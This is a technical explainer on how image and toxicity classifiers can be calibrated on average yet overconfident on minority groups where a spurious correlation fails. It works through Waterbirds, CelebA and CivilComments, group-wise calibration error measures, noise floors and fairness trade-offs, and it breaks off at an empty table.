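# Classifiers That Are Calibrated on Average but Overconfident on Minority Groups Where a Spurious Correlation Breaks

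## Calibration, spurious correlations and the three benchmarks

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes and attaches a probability to its answer. Suppose a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds is given a picture of a gull in front of a bamboo forest, and wrongly answers "landbird" with a probability of 95%. Over a large test set of bird pictures, the same classifier may well be right 95% of the time when it reports 95%, so that its probabilities are good on average. But they are far too high for gulls in forests, because nearly all the waterbirds in its training pictures had water behind them and it learned to rely on the background.

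The gull and its 95% are an illustration, but real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard classifiers on five datasets where a misleading cue predicts the label most of the time. On the group with the lowest accuracy, these classifiers made disproportionately many predictions that were both confident and wrong. The networks were small and dated from the 2010s, so the finding does not settle how newer models behave.

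### Confidence, calibration and calibration error

For each class, the last layer of a neural network outputs a real number, the logit, and a larger logit favours that class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes only the difference between the logits matters. If the gull picture yields a logit of 4.0 for landbird and 1.0 for waterbird, the landbird probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. (Jones and colleagues use the word differently, for half the log-odds, which comes to 1.5 for the gull and 0 for an even split. For two classes both scales put predictions in the same order, but only a probability allows a direct comparison with accuracy.)

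A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of predictions. One wrong answer at 95% doesn't show that a classifier is miscalibrated, since a calibrated classifier should get one in twenty of those wrong. To show that the gull's 95% is too high, we have to choose a set of pictures that includes the gull and count the errors in it, and the result can depend on which set we choose. A classifier can also be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a program that guesses at random between two equally common classes and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated.

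The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages these differences with weights proportional to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented case with 1,000 predictions and three bins.

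| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 57% | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 83% | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 96% | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

The ECE is 1.6 percentage points, which most people would accept as good. Another variant, for binary labels, bins examples by the predicted probability of the positive class and compares that probability with how often the class occurs. If waterbird is the positive class, the gull has a predicted probability of 5% and goes into the lowest bin instead of the highest. The two variants can give different values for the same classifier.

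Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on a set of examples, so it is positive when the classifier is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. In the table, mean confidence is 89.9% and accuracy is 89.5%, which gives a signed gap of +0.4 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the underconfident middle bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two.

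The top bin contains 28 errors. The ECE would be the same whether those 28 pictures were a random mix of birds or all showed a waterbird in a forest.

Temperature scaling is a standard fix for confidence that is too high or too low overall. It divides all of a classifier's logits by one number, the temperature, which the practitioner chooses on held-out data to bring confidence closer to accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence and one below 1 raises them all, without changing the predicted class.

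### Spurious attributes and minority groups

Ordinary training picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has equal weight in the sum, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data gets only 1% of the total weight.

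A spurious attribute is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining it, such as the background in a picture of a bird. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for each combination of label and attribute value, and much of the later work does the same. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. These groups are label-defined, unlike attribute-defined groups, which ignore the label and would put all birds on land together. A minority group is a label-defined group that is rare in training and in which the spurious correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land.

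A synthetic example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), helps explain why a network would rely on the background when the bird is in plain view. The example has two classes, one core feature that always agrees with the label up to a little noise, one spurious feature whose correlation with the label is 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature alone is enough to predict the label with an error probability of about $10^{-11}$, but Idrissi and colleagues scaled the features so that a model learns the spurious one much faster. The ERM model used the spurious feature to separate the majority of each class, then fitted the remaining examples by memorising their noise. This memorisation didn't help at test time because new examples have new noise.

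The strength of the correlation matters too. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) coloured handwritten digits so that a chosen share of each class had that class's colour, then trained a small network to predict only the digit. As that share rose, accuracy on the worst group fell, and the network's last hidden layer carried more information about colour and less about the digit.

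### Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

Most of the measurements in this area come from three public datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) list the group counts for Waterbirds in *Out of Spuriousity*, and Idrissi and colleagues list those for CelebA and CivilComments. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share |
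|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic, no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 55.1% |
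| | Non-toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| | Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 6.6% |
| | Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 4.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues made **Waterbirds** by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. A classifier that used only the background would therefore label 95% of the training images correctly (4,555 of 4,795).

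The ERM classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence did better than this rule. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. As in the synthetic example, the classifier appears to have memorised the exceptions it saw in training, and it misclassified many new ones.

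The test set has different group proportions from the training set, which affects nearly every published average. It contains 2,255 landbirds on each background, land and water, and 642 waterbirds on each. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class to measure the rare groups with some precision. At an accuracy of 60%, a sample of 642 gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the test set had kept the training proportions, it would contain about 68 waterbirds on land, and the standard error would be close to 6 points.

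The drawback is that a plain average over the test set no longer reflects the mix of groups in the training data. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of birds with a matching background, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its raw accuracy on the test set is 87.3%. If the four group accuracies are instead weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do for their averages, the same classifier's accuracy is 97.8%.

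Calibration error on Waterbirds also depends on how the test groups are weighted, so "calibrated on average" is ambiguous unless the weighting is specified. Half the images in the raw test set have a misleading background, compared with one in twenty when the groups are reweighted to match their training proportions. A classifier that is overconfident only on those images can look well calibrated with the reweighting and visibly miscalibrated without it.

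The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, also has balanced backgrounds, with 133 waterbirds on each background and 466 or 467 landbirds on each. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in practice researchers would more likely hold out a random part of their skewed data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. Le and colleagues expect any method tuned on this set to benefit from information about the test distribution. The same objection applies to a temperature fitted on this set.

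**CelebA** contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Blond men are the only minority group. Non-blond women also run against the association between women and blond hair, but they are the largest group. The training set has 1,387 images of blond men, far more than the 56 waterbirds on land, though they make up a smaller share of the data. The ERM classifier of Sagawa and colleagues still reached only 41.1% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 94.8% on average.

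**CivilComments** consists of about 448,000 reader comments from a commenting plugin for independent news sites. The task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity. This attribute is less strongly correlated with the label than the background is in Waterbirds. Of the training comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. In Waterbirds, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the images with land backgrounds and 85.2% of those with water backgrounds.

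Papers also divide CivilComments into groups in different ways. The table uses a coarse division into comments that mention any of eight identities and comments that mention none. Jones and colleagues consider only whether a comment mentions Christianity. Zhang and colleagues evaluate on 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of the eight identities. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and they exclude the roughly 60% of training comments that mention none. Worst-group figures from different divisions are therefore not comparable.

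The direction of the correlation also differs between identities. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.4% of the training comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 28.0% of those that mention white people and 26.9% of those that mention LGBTQ people. For Christians the figure is 9.1%, slightly below the 11.3% for the whole training set.

Toxic comments are the rarer class for every identity, and Zhang and colleagues note that ERM models do worse on them. Class imbalance may therefore explain part of the effect attributed to a spurious correlation in CivilComments. Results from Idrissi and colleagues give this some support. When they sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identity labels in training, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.5%. Sampling all four groups equally often brought it to 72.0%. The evidence is mixed, however, since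 discarding non-toxic comments until the classes were equal in size lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.2%, perhaps because it removed so much data.

ERM specifies only what training minimises, so any measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the rest of the training recipe as well as on the dataset. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% from ERM after 300 passes through the data and 6.7% after a single pass. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and reached 85.5% with the same type of network. On CelebA, their ERM figure is 79.7%, nearly twice the 41.1% above.

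The size of that gap depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If a classifier is right on 60% of waterbirds on land with a mean confidence of 62%, its signed gap is 2 points, and a user could tell from the low confidence that its predictions are unreliable. At a mean confidence of 95%, the gap would be 35 points and the user would have no such warning. How large is the gap in practice on the minority groups of these three benchmarks? Does it shrink with larger models, with pretraining on more data, or with robust training that targets the worst-performing group instead of the average?

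## How calibration is measured within a group

The calibration gap depends partly on how researchers define the groups. The same predictions can be perfectly calibrated on all the men in CelebA and overconfident by tens of percentage points on the blond men.

### Attribute-defined and label-defined groups

Let $X$ be a photograph, let $Y = 1$ if the person in it is blond, and let $f^*(X) = P(Y = 1 \mid X)$ be the true conditional probability, meaning the share of blond people among all photographs that look exactly like this one. If a photograph always shows whether the person is a man, then "all men" is simply a set $G$ of photographs. Among the men to whom $f^*$ assigns the value $v$, the share who are blond is

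$$P(Y=1 \mid f^*(X)=v,\ X \in G) = \mathbb{E}[f^*(X) \mid f^*(X)=v,\ X \in G] = v$$

So $f^*$ is calibrated on the men, and by the same argument on any other group whose membership depends only on the input. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states this in terms of multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. The true conditional probability always meets this requirement when membership in each group depends only on the input.

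The argument holds only if the input reveals the attribute. If some photographs don't show the person's gender, $f^*$ gives men and women who look alike the same probability, which is too high for the men and too low for the women. The data must also come from the population that defines $f^*$. The Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so waterbirds make up 22.2% of its land images, compared with 1.6% in training. A classifier that is calibrated on land images in training can therefore be miscalibrated on land images in the test set.

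In a label-defined group, every example has the same label. All blond men are blond, so a blond probability of 80% is 20 points too low for any set of them, even if 80% is exactly right for photographs that look like theirs. Wu and colleagues make the point precise by letting the function that picks out a group depend on the label as well as the input. If that function is simply $y$, the multicalibration condition at score $v$ is

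$$\mathbb{E}[Y(Y - v) \mid f(X) = v] = 0$$

With labels of 0 and 1, the left side equals $(1-v)\,P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v)$. If $f$ is also calibrated overall, this is $(1-v)v$, which is zero only when $v$ is 0 or 1. The predictor must then output only 0 or 1 and always be right, which is impossible when identical inputs can have different labels.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 men are blond, about the same 2% as in the CelebA training set. The classifier outputs only three values for the probability that a man is blond.

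| Blond probability | Men | Of whom blond | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 9,600 | 24 | Non-blond | 99.75% |
| 32% | 300 | 96 | Non-blond | 68% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | Blond | 80% |

In each row the share of blond men equals the stated probability, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated over all men. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 98.6%. On the 200 blond men, however, it is right 80 times, an accuracy of 40%. Its mean confidence on them is 76.6%, so its signed gap is +36.6 points. On the 9,800 non-blond men the signed gap is −0.7 points, and the two gaps cancel in the average over all men.

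Adjusting the scores would reduce the error for some men only by increasing it for others. A score of 90% instead of 32% would be more accurate for the 96 blond men in the middle row, but far too high for the other 204 men with the same score. To shrink the gap without losing calibration over all men, the classifier has to get better at telling blond men from the rest. A classifier that ignored hair and gave every man a blond probability of 2% would still be calibrated over all men, but on the blond men it would have a confidence of 98% and an accuracy of zero.

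The claim that any honest doubt counts as error holds for the blond probability. For confidence there is an exception. Suppose that at confidence $c$ a calibrated classifier labels $N_1$ men blond and $N_0$ men non-blond. Among the blond men at this level it gets $cN_1$ right and $(1-c)N_0$ wrong, so its accuracy on them is

$$\frac{cN_1}{cN_1 + (1-c)N_0}$$

For any $c$ below 1, this equals $c$ only if $N_1 = N_0$. With 100 "blond" and 100 "non-blond" predictions at 80% confidence, the classifier gets 80 blond men right and 20 wrong, which matches its confidence. With 100 "blond" and 900 "non-blond" predictions, it gets 80 right and 180 wrong, an accuracy of 31%, while its accuracy on non-blond men at the same confidence is 97%. A calibrated classifier will therefore tend to look overconfident on the rarer label and underconfident on the more common one. Class imbalance alone is enough to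 cause this. A spurious attribute makes the imbalance more severe for some examples, in this case men, because blond hair is rarer among men than among people in general.

A positive gap on a minority group is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's probabilities are wrong for that group's inputs. How much of the gap could come from unavoidable uncertainty about the label depends on how clear the inputs are. In Waterbirds the bird is clearly visible, and the true conditional probability is presumably close to 0 or 1 for most images. A classifier that used the image well would have a small gap on waterbirds on land, so a large gap there mostly reflects poor use of the bird's features. CivilComments is less clear-cut because its toxicity labels come from a majority vote of crowdworkers, and even an ideal classifier would be unsure about some comments.

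Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) observe in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that for nearly any imperfect predictor, one can find a group on which it is miscalibrated by collecting the examples it gets wrong. Accuracy on that group is zero by construction, and calibrating the predictor there may amount to making it perfect. They therefore choose groups from the available attributes, such as age or the mention of a religion. This makes their calibration results easier to interpret, but a low calibration error on all men does not show how well calibrated the classifier is on blond men.

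A calibrated classifier can still be unsure within some groups that depend on the label. Wu and colleagues show that a calibrated predictor meets the multicalibration condition for reweightings of the data under which no function of its scores would have a lower squared error, and for combinations of these reweightings. In Waterbirds, one candidate is the set of all birds on the wrong background, meaning waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the test set, 22.2% of these birds are waterbirds, the same share as in the whole test set. Suppose a classifier uses only the bird, and the background depends on the bird only through its label. If the classifier is calibrated on the whole test set, it is also calibrated on this pooled set, however unsure it is about some birds. A classifier that relies on the background would be overconfident on the pooled set. Calibration error there would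 therefore be better evidence of reliance on the background than calibration error on waterbirds on land alone.

### Calibration within groups and equal scores within labels

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result, that two standards of fairness usually conflict. Both standards had been used in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to be arrested again. Critics argued that it was biased because black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. But according to later analyses, its probability estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

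They consider three conditions on a score that estimates the probability of the positive class. Applied to CelebA, with men and women as the two groups, the conditions are:

- The score is calibrated among men and among women.
- Blond men and blond women have the same average score.
- Non-blond men and non-blond women have the same average score.

The first condition concerns groups defined by the attribute, and the other two compare groups defined by the label. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two genders have the same share of blond people. In the second case, giving everyone the same score satisfies all three conditions, but such a score is of little use. The theorem applies to any scoring method, even one that has access to every true conditional probability.

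The reason is short. Let $\mu$ be the share of blond people in one gender, $s_1$ the average score of its blond members and $s_0$ the average score of the others. Calibration makes the average score equal to $\mu$, so

$$\mu s_1 + (1-\mu)s_0 = \mu, \quad\text{or}\quad s_0 = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}(1 - s_1)$$

In the CelebA training set, $\mu/(1-\mu)$ is 0.021 for men and 0.319 for women. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ were the same for both genders, both equations could hold only if prediction were perfect, with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$.

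If blond women have an average score of 0.90, non-blond women must average 0.032. If blond men also average 0.90, non-blond men must average 0.002. If non-blond men instead averaged 0.032, like non-blond women, blond men would need an average score of −0.54, which is impossible.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions hold only approximately, prediction must still be approximately perfect or the shares approximately equal. So a training method that pushes blond men and blond women towards the same scores, and does the same for non-blond people, must give up some calibration within each gender unless its predictions become nearly perfect. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one goal over the other. Someone who reads the scores without knowing the true labels needs calibration within gender, because it ensures that a blond probability of 30% means the same for a man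 as for a woman. Someone worried about errors on blond men will care more about the label-defined groups.

### Measures of calibration error for groups

The simplest measure is each group's ECE, computed only from that group's examples. ECE is unsigned, so it cannot by itself distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

A group's ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of its signed gap, and the two are equal only when no bin's error offsets another's. In the table of 10,000 men, the blond men have a signed gap of +36.6 points but an ECE of 52.6 points. The 16-point difference comes from the 80 predictions at 80% confidence, which are all correct and so count as underconfident by 20 points within the group. They add 8 points to the ECE and subtract 8 from the signed gap, so reading the ECE as overconfidence would overstate how overconfident the classifier is on blond men.

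With two classes, confidence is never below 50%, so a classifier with an accuracy below 50% on a group must be overconfident on it. Sagawa and colleagues found an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, so mean confidence on that group must exceed accuracy by at least 8.9 points. When accuracy is above 50%, ECE and accuracy often don't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, and the reader also needs the mean confidence.

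Jones and colleagues examined the whole distribution of prediction margins rather than an average. They defined the margin as their measure of confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that measure if it is wrong. Confident errors, which an average can hide, appear at the far left of the plot. But margin distributions are hard to compare across papers, and most later work reports ECE.

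Researchers often summarize calibration across groups by the largest error over a stated list of groups, called the worst-group calibration error. Hansen and colleagues prefer this maximum to a weighted mean because a mean raises fairness concerns when groups differ in size or overlap. The maximum depends on which groups are listed. Hansen and colleagues included only groups that made up at least 0.5% of a dataset, because correction algorithms tend to overfit smaller ones. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) uses the same collections of groups, with 18 for CelebA and 13 for CivilComments. A maximum over those 18 groups cannot be compared with a maximum over the four label-defined groups in CelebA, although both may be reported as "max ECE".

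ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, so a prediction that moves from 79.9% to 80.1% can change bins and alter the result. Smoothed ECE replaces the fixed bins with a kernel, which averages over nearby predictions and gives closer ones more weight. The choice of measure can affect whether a method appears to help. Hansen and colleagues trained decision trees on MEPS, a medical survey with about 11,000 records, and then applied an algorithm designed to reduce calibration error across groups. The worst-group error fell clearly by ECE with ten bins, from 0.261 to 0.156, but by smoothed ECE it went from 0.166 to 0.155, which is within the variation between runs.

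Overall ECE and smoothed ECE agreed closely in nearly all the experiments with more than 100,000 examples, but for one type of model they still differed by about 0.1 on a dataset of nearly 200,000 people. Smoothed ECE solves the problem of bin edges, but it is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

The multicalibration error is the measure most likely to mislead a reader who is interested in small groups. In the binned form that Futami and Ishida use, it is

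$$\text{MC} = \max_{g,\,b}\ \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in g \cap b}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\right|$$

where $g$ runs over groups, $b$ runs over bins of the positive-class probability $f(x_i)$, and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset. The sum covers only one group and one bin, but the division is by all $n$ examples, so the error of a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that a group makes up 1% of the data, all its predictions fall in one bin, and they are off by 40 points. It contributes 0.004 to the maximum. A group with half the data and an error of one point in a single bin contributes 0.005, so MC would be 0.005 and the 40-point error would go unnoticed.

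Because of this, Futami and Ishida also report a max ECE that divides each group's error by the group's share of the data. The size-weighted error is useful for estimating how much total error a correction could remove, but it is the wrong measure for deciding whether to trust the predictions on a rare group.

### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on a finite sample. Its accuracy in each bin differs a little from its confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. Small groups have few examples per bin, so their ECE is higher even when the classifier is equally well calibrated on them.

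A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a group has $n$ independent examples in $B$ equally filled bins, that the classifier is perfectly calibrated on it, and that the probability $p$ of a correct prediction gives about the same $p(1-p)$ in every bin. Each bin has $n/B$ examples, so the standard deviation of its observed accuracy is $\sqrt{Bp(1-p)/n}$. If a bin has enough examples for the error to be roughly normal, the average absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times this, which gives

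$$\text{ECE}_{\text{floor}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

The table uses 15 bins and $p(1-p) = 0.1$, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The third column shows the result with all the examples in a single bin, and the last gives the standard error of the signed gap under the same assumptions.

| Examples in group | ECE floor, 15 equal bins | ECE floor, one bin | Standard error of signed gap |
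|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 133 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 642 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 18,217 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of 0.11 on a group of 83 examples, but the same value would be alarming on a group of 18,217. The rows for 133 and 642 examples correspond to the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, respectively. The floor is higher when accuracy is lower, and at 60% accuracy it is 0.060 for 642 examples.

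The formula gives the floor for evenly filled bins, and uneven bins lower it. Bins of equal width are usually very uneven because most neural networks place most of their predictions near 100%. A two-class classifier also leaves about half of the bins empty when they cover confidence from 0 to 1, because its confidence in the class it predicts is at least 50%. At most eight of 15 bins can then contain examples, which lowers the floor for 83 examples to 0.078 if those eight are equally full. The normal approximation is rough when each of 15 bins holds only five or six examples, and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.116 instead of 0.107. A researcher who has the individual predictions can avoid these approximations by simulation, randomly marking each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, computing the ECE, and repeating this many times.

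Subtracting the floor from every reported value would be a mistake, because the floor matters most for values near it. When the true gap in each bin is much larger than the chance error, chance errors raise the difference in some bins and lower it in others, so they mostly cancel. A group of 83 with a true gap of 40 points in every bin would show an ECE close to 0.40, not 0.51.

Unlike ECE, the signed gap has an expected value of zero for a calibrated group of any size. Its standard error on 83 examples is 3.5 points. It is therefore easier to interpret than ECE for small groups, and its sign shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

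Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within a wide bin, so the ECE can be too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can either overestimate or underestimate the true calibration error, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the total bias with one term that shrinks as $1/B$ and another that grows as $\sqrt{B/n}$, the same rate as the noise floor. This bound is smallest when $B$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$. By that rule, a group of 83 should have about one sixth as many bins as a group of 18,217. Using 15 bins for every group makes the ECE of the small groups noisier than it needs to be.

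Another option is to estimate the squared calibration error. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an estimator whose expected value is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, which removes the floor. The estimator is approximately normally distributed in large samples. It still has some bias when the model is miscalibrated, and squaring discards the sign.

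Taking the maximum over groups makes the noise worse. For a classifier perfectly calibrated on all four groups of the Waterbirds test set, with 15 equally filled bins and $p(1-p) = 0.1$, the floor is 0.021 for each landbird group and 0.039 for each waterbird group. The worst-group calibration error would be slightly above 0.04 and would nearly always come from a waterbird group, because those groups are smaller. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, point out a similar problem with the multicalibration error. The worst group, bin and sign are chosen using the data, so a new sample can change the choice. A worst-group figure is much more informative if the paper also names the group and gives its size.

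## Why a good average can hide an overconfident minority

A small group's errors also have little effect on an average, so a large gap in that group can go unnoticed. Two other causes make the gap large. The spurious attribute does predict the label in the training data, so a network can rely on it and still be well calibrated on that data. The network also has very few examples from which to learn the exceptions.

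### The arithmetic of averaging

If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of a dataset and has a signed gap $d_g$, the signed gap over the whole dataset is

$$D = \sum_g w_g\, d_g$$

A group of weight $w$ with signed gap $d$ therefore moves the average by only $wd$. The two minority groups in Waterbirds make up 5.0% of the training data (240 of 4,795 images), so a 40-point gap on both moves the average by 2 points. If only the waterbirds on land had that gap, the average would move by 0.5 points. The same gap on the blond men in CelebA would move that dataset's average by 0.3 points.

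Even those small amounts can cancel out. If the classifier is underconfident by 2.1 points on the other 95% of Waterbirds, for example with 99% accuracy and 96.9% mean confidence, the average signed gap is zero.

The same calculation can also be used to work back from the average gap to the minority's gap. Suppose a paper reports an average signed gap of +1 point, all of it from one minority. If that minority is the two small Waterbirds groups together, their gap is 20 points. If it is waterbirds on land alone, the gap is 86 points. For blond men the formula gives 117 points, which is larger than a signed gap can be, so an average gap of one point is consistent with any gap for blond men.

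ECE obeys a similar limit. Within each bin, the difference between confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' differences, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. With the same bins for every group, it follows that

$$\text{ECE} \le \sum_g w_g\,\text{ECE}_g$$

A classifier with an ECE of 1 point on the Waterbirds majority and 40 points on its minority groups has an overall ECE of at most 3 points.

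Whether the average hides the minorities' overconfidence depends on how the groups are weighted. In the raw Waterbirds test set, where the minorities are half the images, a gap of 40 points on them moves the average by 20 points and is hard to miss. But *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), like Sagawa and colleagues, weights the test groups by their training shares. Averaging the groups' signed gaps this way gives the exact average for the training mix, but averaging their ECEs gives only the upper bound above. To get the ECE for the training mix, a researcher has to weight the individual images before averaging within bins.

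CelebA has no balanced test set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 test examples, or 0.9%, about the same share as in training. The raw test average therefore hides the group as much as the training average does. However, 180 examples are enough to check the group separately, since the standard error at 41% accuracy is 3.7 percentage points.

### A predictor that sees only the background

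Suppose a predictor receives only the background of each Waterbirds image and reports how often each kind of bird appears on that background in the training set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists these frequencies. Of the 3,554 training images with land backgrounds, 3,498 show landbirds, so the predictor outputs "landbird" with 98.4% confidence for land. Of the 1,241 with water backgrounds, 1,057 show waterbirds, so it outputs "waterbird" with 85.2% confidence for water.

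| Group | Training images | Prediction | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Landbird | 98.4% | 100% | −1.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Landbird | 98.4% | 0% | +98.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Waterbird | 85.2% | 100% | −14.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Waterbird | 85.2% | 0% | +85.2 |

This predictor is exactly calibrated on the training distribution because it outputs only two probabilities, and each equals the observed frequency. Its ECE is therefore zero for any choice of bins, and its mean confidence and accuracy are both 95.0%. Yet it misclassifies every waterbird on land with 98.4% confidence. On the two minority groups, confidence exceeds accuracy by 88 points on average, but in the overall average this is canceled by 4.7 points of underconfidence on the much larger majority groups.

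The same predictor does badly on the balanced test set. Its accuracy falls to 50% while its mean confidence is 91.8%, and its ECE is 41.8 points.

Ordinary training rewards this behaviour. A predictor that ignored the image and always gave waterbirds their overall frequency of 23.2% would have an average log loss of 0.54. Using the background lowers this to 0.17, so a network can remove more than two thirds of the loss without using the bird at all. More generally, Le and colleagues note that networks under-learn the features that would work everywhere when an easy feature is enough to reduce the overall loss.

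### Adding evidence from the bird

Real networks also use the bird. To see how the two kinds of evidence combine, it helps to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. For a two-class network this is the difference between the logits. Let $b$ be the background and $s$ whatever the network extracts from the bird. If the background depends on the bird only through its label, Bayes' rule gives

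$$\log\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid b,s)}{P(\text{landbird}\mid b,s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid b)}{P(\text{landbird}\mid b)} + \log\frac{p(s\mid \text{waterbird})}{p(s\mid \text{landbird})}$$

For a land background, the first term on the right is $\log(56/3498)$, or −4.13, so the evidence from the bird must exceed +4.13 to change the prediction to waterbird. This means the bird's appearance must be over 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A factor of about 3.3 comes from landbirds being more common overall, and the remaining factor of 19 comes from the background. For a landbird on water, the threshold is only 5.7 to 1 in favour of landbird, which is one reason to expect waterbirds on land to be the worst group.

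If a gull in a forest has visible features that favour waterbird by 10 to 1, its waterbird probability is $10/(10+62.5)$, or 14%, so the classifier answers "landbird" with 86% confidence. The answer is wrong, but 86% is the right probability on the training distribution, because 86% of the land images with equally strong evidence for waterbird do show landbirds. Against water, the same bird would get a waterbird probability of 98%.

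How good does the evidence from the bird have to be before the gap closes? A simple model gives an idea. Suppose the last term in the equation is normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation $\delta$ in both. Its mean must then be $+\delta^2/2$ for waterbirds and $-\delta^2/2$ for landbirds. With equally common classes and no background, a classifier using this evidence would have an accuracy of $\Phi(\delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When the classifier combines the evidence correctly with a land background, its accuracy on waterbirds on land is

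$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2/2 - 4.13}{\delta}\right)$$

| Accuracy from the bird alone, equal classes | Accuracy on waterbirds on land | Mean confidence there | Signed gap (points) |
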